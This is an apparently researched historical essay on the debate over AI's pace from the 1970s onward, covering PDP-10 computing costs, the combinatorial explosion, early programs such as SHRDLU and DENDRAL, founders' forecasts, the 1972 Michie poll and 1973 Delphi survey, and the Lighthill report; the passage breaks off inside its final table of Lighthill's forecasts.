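# Is AI progress faster or slower than its critics expect? The debate from 1973 through the 1980s and the record of forecasts about computing power

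## What could computers and AI programs do in 1973?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing games, proving theorems, following instructions in English or recognising what is in front of a camera. The field took shape around 1950, when the first general-purpose electronic computers came into use, and people have disagreed about its pace for most of the time since. Enthusiasts have forecast machines that match an adult human, while critics have pointed to earlier forecasts that failed. In an influential round of the argument in Britain in 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told the government that the field had disappointed. Nearly every version of the dispute involves computer hardware, because defenders of AI have often responded to disappointments by pointing to the faster machines on the way.

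### The machines

Many of the leading AI laboratories used the same computer, the PDP-10, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) first delivered in 1967. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) called it the standard machine for AI research. AI researchers had also influenced its design. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1977), a history by DEC engineers, names John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, among the advisers on the PDP-6, the PDP-10's close predecessor.

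Datapro's *DECsystem-10* (1972), a report for computer buyers, lists complete systems at $401,400 to $1,255,000. The basic processor, the KA10, cost $170,000, filled two cabinets and drew about 10 kilowatts. Memory came in blocks of 64K words at $80,000 each, where K means 1,024 and a word is the 36 binary digits the machine handled at one time. The KA10 could use at most 256K words, a little over one megabyte, which cost nearly twice as much as the processor. The Stanford AI Laboratory (1973) had 256K words, which its researchers shared through more than sixty display terminals.

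The usual measure of speed was MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or copying a word from memory. Writers often rate the PDP-10 at about 1 MIPS, and Moravec assumed the same speed, one instruction per microsecond. That is high for the KA10, the machine most laboratories had. Bell and colleagues give it an average of 0.38 MIPS. Datapro's timings are consistent with this, since an addition took 2.6 microseconds, or about 385,000 additions a second. A multiplication took 9.8 microseconds, so any single MIPS figure is rough. An error of a factor of two or three matters little in comparisons that run to factors of thousands.

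Each researcher got only part of that speed. Moravec, who was trying to make a vehicle steer by television camera, estimated that sharing the machine left each user about a tenth of its power, and that writing in a convenient programming language made programs another ten times slower. Even when nothing else was running on the machine, a carefully written program needed at least 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to a million-pixel image.

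DEC built the KA10 from separate transistors. Its successor of 1972, the KI10, used integrated circuits, or chips, in which a manufacturer makes many transistors and their connections together on one piece of silicon. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore had observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. This is Moore's law. It concerns the number of components and nothing else, although smaller components have usually been cheaper and faster as well. A laboratory with a fixed budget cares more about price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. The figures from Bell and colleagues allow a rough calculation for three generations of the PDP-10's processor:

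| Processor | First shipped | Circuits | Average MIPS | Processor price | Price per MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KA10 | 1967 | separate transistors | 0.38 | $150,000 | about $395,000 |
| KI10 | 1972 | integrated circuits | 0.72 | $200,000 | about $278,000 |
| KL10 | 1975 | faster integrated circuits | 1.8 | $250,000 | about $139,000 |

The price of a MIPS fell by a factor of 2.8 in about eight years, so it halved roughly every five. Moravec found that the price of a transistor fell tenfold every five years from 1950 to 1975, so it halved about every eighteen months. Part of the gap arises because the table leaves out memory, which was also getting cheaper. In mid-1972 DEC cut the prices of whole systems by 15 to 35 percent, largely because it had taken over a memory factory. Another part of the gap was a commercial choice, since DEC had mostly used better components to build a faster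 processor at a slightly higher price. Its engineers expected a much bigger price drop when they aimed for a small machine instead. In *Small Machine R & D*, a confidential memo to DEC's management, Fagerquist and Bingham (1976) forecast a complete system about as fast as the KA10 for 20 percent of what a processor then cost, and named over-optimism as the biggest risk to manage.

### How the programs worked

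Most AI programs of the period worked by search. The programmer described a starting situation, a set of permitted actions and a goal, and the program tried sequences of actions until one of them reached the goal. This method scales poorly because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step.

A robot that can do five different things at each step has 25 possible plans of two steps, about 9.8 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. If checking one plan takes 1,000 instructions, a KA10 can check 380 plans a second. It would need about seven hours to check all the ten-step plans and nearly 8,000 years to check all the twenty-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster would still need eight years for the twenty-step plans, and in seven hours it could search plans of fourteen steps instead of ten. AI researchers call this multiplication of possibilities the combinatorial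 explosion. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, called it the field's "natural enemy" in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), and wrote that almost the whole craft consisted of ways to fight it.

Programs narrowed the search mainly with heuristics, rules of thumb taken from human knowledge of a problem that tell a program which possibilities to skip. If the robot has to fetch a box, a sensible rule is to ignore any action that takes it further from the box. If this rule leaves two actions worth trying at each step instead of five, there are only about a million plans of twenty steps, and the KA10 finishes in 46 minutes. The rule fails, however, if the only route to the box starts by going away from it, for instance around a wall. Mathematicians had worked out conditions under which some kinds of heuristic search still guarantee the best solution, but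 programmers had to test most practical rules by trying them. Michie described such heuristics as a way of smuggling human knowledge in "through the back door", and he saw nothing wrong with that.

Sometimes the right piece of knowledge makes search unnecessary. Michie's example was McCarthy's puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover an eight-by-eight checkerboard with two opposite corner squares removed. A program that tries one placement after another runs into the combinatorial explosion. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board, and the same reasoning applies to a board of any even size. In 1973 a person had to supply this insight. How to express knowledge so that a machine could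 find and use such facts for itself was known as the representation problem, and the Stanford AI Laboratory considered it the key problem of the field.

### Four programs

Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program, usually called SHRDLU, that carried on a typed conversation about toy blocks. According to *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), it had a vocabulary of 200 words, used about 80K words of memory and took 5 to 20 seconds per sentence on a PDP-10. In his sample conversation, the program was told to find a block taller than the one in the robot's hand and put it into the box. It worked out what "one" and "it" referred to, set down the block in the hand and moved the taller one. It could also explain an earlier action by tracing back through its record of goals, and it could build a "steeple" once Winograd had defined the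 word. But the hand and the blocks were only a drawing on a screen, and the program had the size, colour and position of every object from the start, so it did not have to recognise objects by sight.

DENDRAL, a Stanford program, worked on real problems in chemistry. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. DENDRAL used that record to find the most plausible structure for the molecule, as *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) explains. The program used stored chemical knowledge to list the fragments that any answer must contain and those that no answer may contain. Michie reports that for one compound, 11,428,365 arrangements of the atoms were theoretically possible. DENDRAL's rules cut them to 22,366, and one further laboratory measurement left a single candidate.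 For another compound of the same family, the program ended with 21 candidates. Still, Michie judged that DENDRAL did better than postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of molecule. It became the model for the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to a narrow problem.

Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California, had a planning program called STRIPS. In one problem that Michie describes, the robot had to push objects between rooms until a box stood in a particular room, without ever leaving a certain wedge in the same room as a box. STRIPS combined heuristic search with formal logic, and it stored successful plans to reuse parts of them. A planner that uses formal logic also needs statements of everything that an action leaves unchanged. Michie wrote that these statements made planning unmanageable for a program that relied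 on logic alone, even in an imaginary world with two places and three actions.

The Edinburgh robot Freddy put together a toy car and a toy boat from a heap of wooden parts. *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (Ambler and colleagues, 1973) describes how it recognised the parts with an overhead camera and then assembled them by feel. If it recognised nothing in the heap, it pushed its hands through the pile and looked again, a member of the team recalls in the University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories*. Teaching it a new task took an hour of showing it the parts and a day or two of programming. Freddy took about 16 hours to build the two toys, and the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* attributes the slowness to the limited computing power available to control its movements. Its main computer, a British Elliott 4130, started with 64K 24-bit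 words of memory, about a sixth of what the Stanford laboratory had.

All four did best in small, restricted worlds where their makers had written down most of what mattered. Outside such worlds, tasks that people find trivial were often the harder ones. According to National Museums Scotland, which displays Freddy, the Edinburgh team set out to match a few abilities of a five-year-old and found that they had underestimated the child's abilities. Michie drew a similar contrast between flying to the Moon and walking to the tobacconist. The Apollo spacecraft's computer did not need to be able to plan, because a few equations described its surroundings and programmers had prepared for every likely event. Someone walking to the tobacconist might find the front door locked or the stairs blocked. Michie listed seven abilities that a complete system would need for such an errand, including making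 plans, recovering from mistakes and learning general rules from past failures. He thought each existed in some experimental program by 1973, but researchers still understood very little about learning general rules, which he considered the most important ability.

### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about the pace of AI tend to mix up how fast hardware improves, how fast AI improves, and how much AI benefits from better hardware.

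Hardware progress is easier to measure than progress in AI programs. Prices and MIPS figures show how quickly the PDP-10 line improved, but they don't measure what AI programs could do.

AI has no unit of measurement like the MIPS. A program can be compared with people at a given task, as Michie did with DENDRAL and the chemists, but success with mass spectra is little evidence of ability in conversation or vision. Progress in theory is even harder to quantify. In a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy called this theoretical progress "disappointingly slow" at a time when computers were steadily getting cheaper. He mainly blamed wrong or inadequate ideas about method, and did not mention the machines.

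How much a faster computer helps depends on the task. It would have shortened Freddy's 16 hours roughly in proportion to its speed, at least until the motors became the limit. A thousandfold gain in speed would let the robot that searches blindly through its plans search four steps further. A program that only tries placements can't solve the domino puzzle on a large board at any speed, unless someone gives it the fact about the colours. A forecaster in 1973 could therefore have predicted the computers of 1990 exactly and still have badly overestimated or underestimated what AI programs would do with them.

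## What did AI researchers of the time predict, and were they right?

Critics of AI usually quote the same few forecasts, made by people who founded the field or worked close to it. Most of these forecasts predicted human-level AI (a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work an adult human can), or something near it, by dates that passed long ago. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), an analyst at the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, traced many of them to the original texts. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate the best-known predictions.

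### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped write some of the first AI programs, said in a 1957 talk that machines already existed that could think, learn and create. He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date. He set a ten-year deadline for two narrower achievements, predicting that a computer would become world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

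In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and services delivered face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines do better. If a machine does ten times as much office work as a person and twice as much digging, it pays to put the machine in the office and leave the person on the digger. Simon's qualification therefore limits his forecast of who would hold which jobs in 1980, but it doesn't change his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong.

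Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was more definite. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s. Minsky did not think that faster machines were the main requirement. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it just had more memory. A smartphone of 2015 was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704, but nobody that year had a program that would have made one as intelligent as a person.

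I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, published the most explicit forecasts of when AI would reach a given level. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1962 he was predicting 1978 and estimating the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that the hard part was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine at the level of a human baby would then cost many times more, and going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would cost only a little extra.

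Good's later forecasts were about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, which is a higher standard than human-level AI. In 1965 he thought one would probably be built before 2000, and in 1970 he estimated 1994, plus or minus ten years. The SIGART Newsletter (1972), a bulletin for American AI researchers, reported that he also believed such a machine would follow within five years of a program able to beat the world chess champion, a deadline that passed in 2002.

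Good's five-year rule fitted a common view of chess at the time. According to a 1983 recollection that Muehlhauser quotes, many of the first AI researchers believed that a few principles produced all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles as well in chess as anywhere else. If they were right, a champion chess program would have been most of the way to general intelligence. In practice, programs became very strong at chess but could do little else.

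Other prominent people were more careful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming over the ten or twenty years after 1963, but nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells unless brain science made a breakthrough. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who worked on computing, cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left about five years to develop a working partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

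The optimists did not persuade everyone. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, listened to McCarthy and Minsky at the 1961 panel. When told what the 704 would eventually do, he asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a much longer critique in 1965. Muehlhauser had expected it to be poor, but after reading it he judged that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

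### The "three to eight years" remark

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* article about the robot Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months, the quotation continued, it would reach genius level. Darrach wrote that many of the other researchers he asked found this somewhat wishful, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years".

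Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called it made up. There are good reasons to believe him. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that the team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach because they were changing computers during his visit. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, while one historian of AI wrote that it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

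Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 is harder to confirm. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years of hard work. The earliest similar statement by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, when McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years and said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs first. McCarthy seems to have been much more hopeful in 1963. Muehlhauser cites Moravec's later statement that McCarthy founded the Stanford laboratory that year to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Minsky's signed forecast of 1967 shows that he was too optimistic, even though the *Life* quotation is poor evidence of what he thought.

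### The poll of 1972

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were polled about the future of the field. Michie published the results in February 1973, commenting that such forecasts had no objective basis and that one could only record samples of opinion. He wrote almost nothing about how the poll was run. *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that he may not have run it himself.

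One question asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. Michie printed the answers only as a graph, but a table published later in 1973 appears to hold the same data. From that table Muehlhauser gives the following split:

| Human-level AI expected | By year | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| within 20 years | 1992 | 27% |
| in 20 to 50 years | 2022 | 32% |
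| in more than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. AI Impacts writes that almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, which can't be right if 27 percent expected twenty years or less. The middle row is imprecise because there seem to have been only five answers to choose from, so someone who thought 35 years most likely may have had to round up to fifty. Nobody appears to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

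By the end of 2022 no machine could do the full range of an adult's intellectual work, so 59 percent of the answers were too early. The largest group, the 42 percent who expected a longer wait, was right. The median answer of fifty years was too early, but far better than Simon's twenty years or Good's sixteen.

The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Most respondents still expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than make it wither. Michie also described a less dramatic danger, which a working party had discussed at Lake Como in June 1972. Cities might come to depend on computer networks for electricity, police, banking and hospitals, and people might no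 longer fully understand or control those networks. The working party's suggestions included auditing computer programs and building programs that could explain other programs.

### The Delphi survey of 1973

Questions about human-level AI take decades to settle, but a group of Californian researchers asked about nearer and more specific developments. In October 1972 the SIGART Newsletter announced that three professional societies in the San Francisco area would draw up a questionnaire on future events in AI. It was to be a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reported the results, and the same four researchers wrote an account for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974).

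In one survey, 41 AI experts considered 21 products, invented by the organisers, that progress in AI might make possible. Over three rounds, they estimated when prototypes and commercial versions would appear and judged whether the uses were desirable. The organisers acknowledged that the rounds took about five hours of each expert's time, and that some participants disliked the method and answered half-heartedly. Participants also rated their own expertise, but true experts tended to be modest and novices inflated theirs. Most ratings therefore bunched around "moderately expert", which made it hard to give the best-informed answers more weight. Participants in a separate workshop considered the same list and agreed that at least thirteen of the products, including a machine that used the eyes and brain of a living animal, were feasible and likely within fifteen years, or by about 1989.

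IEEE Spectrum gives the experts' expected dates for prototypes in rounded form. Seven of the products can be compared with later events:

| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | late 1970s | San Francisco's police were searching fingerprints by computer in 1984; reliable matching of faces came in the 2010s |
| Industrial robot that sees and handles parts | about 1980 | General Motors and Edinburgh had both demonstrated simple versions by 1973 |
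| Automatic medical diagnostician | about 1980 | In 2018 US regulators first authorised a program to detect a disease, diabetic damage to the eye, without a doctor reading the images |
| Universal game player that can learn a new game | 1980 | From 2005 programs competed at games whose rules they received just before play |
| Robot tutor close to the level of a human teacher | early 1980s | Khan Academy, an education charity, introduced a conversational tutor in 2023 |
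| Talking typewriter for normal speech | mid-1980s | Dragon Systems sold dictation software for continuous speech in 1997 |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | mid-1980s | Surgeons in Utah implanted an artificial heart in 1982; livers and lungs proved much harder |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they were predicting when prototypes would appear, and several of the later events are products in use. Even allowing a few years for that, their forecasts for the typewriter, the tutor, the game player and the diagnostician were too early. IBM did have an experimental dictation machine in the mid-1980s with a vocabulary of thousands of words, but the speaker had to pause after each word. The experts had forecast a machine that could take dictation at normal speed with no more errors than a human typist makes. The diagnostician came nearly forty years late and handled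 only one disease. The experts did best on factory robots and fingerprints, where a machine can work in a controlled setting with a narrow range of inputs.

The organisers' article lists unsolved problems, including the representation problem and how a program could pick out the relevant objects in a picture or the separate words in a stream of speech. They also noted that programs for logical deduction took longer to prove something when they had more facts. To show how much knowledge ordinary language requires, they described a car running over a toy in a driveway, followed by several remarks about "it". Only someone who knows about driveways can tell that the "it" that had to be repaved was not the toy. A talking typewriter and a tutor would both need much of this knowledge. The organisers warned of a tendency to overestimate the near future and underestimate the more distant one, but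 the experts still expected both machines within about a dozen years.

### Were early researchers generally too optimistic?

The usual evidence on whether AI researchers predicted accurately is a collection of published forecasts assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the collection and found that people who publish a date for human-level AI tend to put it about two decades ahead, regardless of when they are writing. If that is true of AI researchers in general, their timelines carry very little information.

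Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, objected that the 1972 poll does not fit this picture. The poll had 63 respondents by her count, and their median answer was fifty years, while the MIRI collection contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Armstrong and Sotala had entered the whole poll as one prediction, so it counted no more than a single remark by Good. Grace also observed that fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, so the computer scientists of 1972 were, if anything, less optimistic than their successors.

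Her objection is strong against the idea that researchers have always said "twenty years", but weaker as a defence of their accuracy. When she wrote in January 2015, only the 27 percent who had expected human-level AI by 1992 had been proved wrong, so she could say that almost three quarters of the forecasts were still open. The 2022 date has since passed, and most of the respondents' forecasts proved too early. The poll is also a single sample that nobody can check, because no one knows how the 67 respondents were chosen.

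The published predictions are an even worse sample. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the collection's 65 individual forecasts came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had ties to some of these people, since MIRI had created the website that carried most of Kruel's interviews and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the circle of futurists. In his own reading, Muehlhauser came across several other forecasts that the collection lacked, and he suspected that people with different contacts would have found a rather different set.

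A collection of published forecasts also leaves out everyone who never published one. The vast majority of early AI papers contain no forecast of human-level AI, and Muehlhauser thinks it possible that most of the first researchers were more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. Simon, Minsky and Good were certainly too optimistic, by decades. There is hardly any evidence about whether ordinary researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic as well. The Delphi survey suggests that even in 1973, after many early hopes had failed, experts badly underestimated how long machines would take to cope with language. Experts did become more reluctant to name a date for human-level AI. The collection has only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and both men based their dates on the growth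 of computing power.

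## What did the Lighthill report say, and has its forecast held?

In September 1971, Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, wrote to James Lighthill about a review of AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, and he had never worked on AI. The council was the main public funder of science in British universities, and AI researchers were applying to it for more and more grants. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, also wanted money for expensive American computers. Lighthill billed the council for 39 days of work. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) called his survey a "highly personal view", meant to show other lay people how the field looked to him after two months of reading, letters and conversations.

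The survey was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), *What is science for?*, uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him a steer beforehand. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, calls it quite a strong steer and mentions the council's worries about the cost of the American machines. But Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. The steer gives reason to doubt that the council wanted an open verdict, but it doesn't affect whether Lighthill's arguments were right.

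The council published the survey in April 1973, without Lighthill's comments on particular British projects. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) also contains comments by four scientists: Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist; Roger Needham, a computer scientist; Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind; and Donald Michie.

### The three categories

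Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating or working out chemical structures. Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models of the brain and of mental processes that scientists could compare with experiments. He approved of both. He put category B between them, with the letter standing for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" to mean a device that mimics human abilities without replacing people in useful work, and he was willing to call Winograd's conversational program SHRDLU one. He thought the main justification for building robots was that the results might help researchers in A and C. If they didn't, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject.

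Most of Lighthill's critics attacked this scheme first. McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that it left out what should be the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving apart from both applications and brains. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for basic research. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels and argued that the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is the science of aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel. He admitted that the equivalent science for AI was still primitive.

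The categories also affected who got the credit. Jackson, in *Reply to Lam* (1990), pointed out that anyone who classes expert systems as A can't credit their success to B, although the ideas behind them had mixed origins. Michie was poorly placed to object to the categories, because in a mid-1960s study for the council he had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have based his division of the field on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

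Two of the four commentators were closer to Lighthill. Needham largely agreed with him. He called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a varied set of activities, and said the council should neither ban nor favour them as a group. Bushell places Longuet-Higgins firmly on Lighthill's side, but his printed comment is more mixed. Longuet-Higgins agreed that AI was valuable chiefly for what it could teach us about human thought, and he suggested the name "cognitive science" for such work. But he also sympathised with Sutherland's case for basic research, and thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software.

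### The disappointments

Lighthill compared AI work in category A with what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same years. An automatic landing system built with classical control technology had satisfied the British authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy replied that this system relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway, and that a machine would need AI to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight and notice the cows on it.

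Lighthill's other examples were harder to rebut. Printed letters had proved surprisingly difficult for machines to read, and handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". Speech recognition worked only with very small vocabularies. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little useful result, as the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1966. He made an exception for DENDRAL, the chemistry program, and concluded from it that programs succeeded when their makers put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject, and that attempts at general methods failed.

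He was milder about category C. He wrote that computer models had helped psychologists reject theories that could not be made to work, although most people who had entered the field around 1962 now admitted they had been naive. Within this category, he most harshly criticized plans to build teaching programs that would write their own material in ordinary language, which he called "singularly untimely and unpromising".

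Category B had disappointed Lighthill most. Robots used large amounts of computer time just to distinguish everyday objects with very different shapes, and general problem-solving programs did poorly on actual problems. He also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives are irrelevant to the value of the work. He argued that building robots has a scientific purpose because it forces researchers to use raw pictures of the world. Researchers had not realised how messy such pictures are, or how much people tidy a problem before giving it to a computer, until they tried this.

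Michie questioned how thoroughly Lighthill had researched the report. It names about fifty people whose writings or comments had helped Lighthill, but Michie wrote that Lighthill had read the leading Americans on the list without asking for their opinions. Michie gave differing accounts of whether Lighthill asked to see Freddy, Edinburgh's own robot, when he visited. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not. Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, recalled that Lighthill did ask, but did not want the project's leaders to operate or explain it.

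Lighthill argued his case again in a debate at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017), an Edinburgh University page for the recording, dates the debate to June 1973. The BBC programme was titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. Lighthill was very pessimistic that computers, "even the very largest", could give robots anything like human intelligence. The other speakers were Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist of vision who had helped plan the Edinburgh robot work.

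In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy argued that machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, so the field should not be called a failure after 25 years. He defended the use of games and toy problems by asking whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. He thought the British groups were doing well, given their weak computers. But he accepted as legitimate the complaint that too many researchers were satisfied to make a computer do something new and learned little about how intelligence works. McCarthy's *General Line Concerning Lighthill Report* (1973) was more critical and described AI as "in bad theoretical shape". In his published review, he called the field only moderately successful, with solid progress that was faster than in most social sciences but slower than in many physical sciences.

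### The argument from the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. If a program has to consider every possible combination of the facts it knows, each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. A computer twice as fast can therefore handle only one more fact, and a computer a million times as fast can handle only twenty more. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion had been "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

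The same argument applies to searches that proceed in steps. If each step multiplies the possibilities by *b*, a machine *k* times faster lets a program that tries them all search only log *k* / log *b* steps further in the same time. For the robot with five possible actions, a thousandfold gain in speed adds only about 4.3 steps.

None of the commentators disputed the mathematics of the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy objected that AI researchers had known about it from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by the usual definition a device for reducing it. Lighthill answered that heuristics contain knowledge people have put in, so the programmer deserves the credit for the intelligence. He also doubted that heuristics would be enough once a program had to handle a large body of knowledge.

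Sutherland considered the first answer beside the point, because basic AI research was about how to put knowledge to use. He called the second "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. He conceded that nobody could yet see how to make programs create their own heuristics. Needham asked whether any general principles governed heuristics. He knew of one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about searches guided by estimates of the remaining distance, and doubted that there were many more to find.

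The formula supports Lighthill only if *b* stays the same. If a good heuristic leaves the robot two actions worth trying instead of five, the same thousandfold gain in speed allows about ten extra steps instead of 4.3. Better heuristics therefore make faster computers more useful. Lighthill's pessimism also depended on the assumption that people would have to write such heuristics by hand for one narrow subject after another. This was a fair description of the programs that worked in 1972.

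### The effect on British funding

After 1973 Britain went through what people later called an AI winter, a period when confidence in AI and funding for it fall sharply. According to the introduction to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report*, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and the council that lasted almost a decade. Michie recalled that the Freddy project was cancelled in February 1973, two months before the report came out but well after it had begun to circulate in government. Many trained researchers moved abroad. Substantial public funding resumed in the early 1980s with the Alvey programme.

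There is good evidence that the report itself made a difference. In June 1972 the council's computing committee had marked machine intelligence for increased support, and according to Michie the council had endorsed this plan and never formally withdrew it. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) suggested why one man's opinion could count for so much. Lam, a former civil servant, had sat on a government research board and on a jury, and he found that both were grateful when any member expressed a strong view. He also thought the report most influenced the many people who never read it.

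The report was not the only cause, though. The steer that Agar found means that someone at the council already had doubts when Lighthill started writing. The Edinburgh department was quarrelling over computers and administration, and Gregory had left in 1970. Even Sutherland, who defended basic AI, told the council that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He said there were too few first-class researchers to justify spending £1 million at once, and recommended a PDP-10 and generous support for a few able people over five to seven years. The council could have accepted much of Lighthill's criticism and still followed that advice. The report probably gave people who already had doubts a respectable reason to overrule the committee.

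Lighthill might also have made his own forecasts come true by cutting off the research. Lam ruled this out because so much work went on elsewhere. Michie objected that Britain had produced a substantial share of the world's best AI research, though in 1973 he had estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Lam later conceded that nobody can test whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill. In the same exchange, *Comments on Martin Lam's article* (Sparck Jones and Lam, 1990), Karen Sparck Jones said progress was also slow because few people worked on AI. Cambridge had about twenty-five times as many graduate students in biology as in AI.

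### The forecasts after 25 years and after 54

Lighthill looked 25 years ahead, to 1997, and declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. Some of his most quoted remarks were judgements about what was feasible in 1972, and readers have treated them as forecasts. Four of the narrower ones are easy to check:

| Lighthill in 1972 | The position in 1990, according to Lam | Later |
|---|---|---|
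| Handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach" | Mainly still true, but machines could verify signatures, and Japanese systems read clearly written characters | From 1996 American banks used a neural network to read handwritten amounts on cheques |
| Machine recognition of ordinary speech had "wholly wasted" large sums | No system for continuous speech on the market; prototypes knew about 2,000 words | Dragon Systems sold continuous dictation software in 1997 |
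| Poor prospects for translation programs "versatile enough to be commercially valuable" | Several on sale, though people had to edit the results | Google opened a free translation service in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016 |
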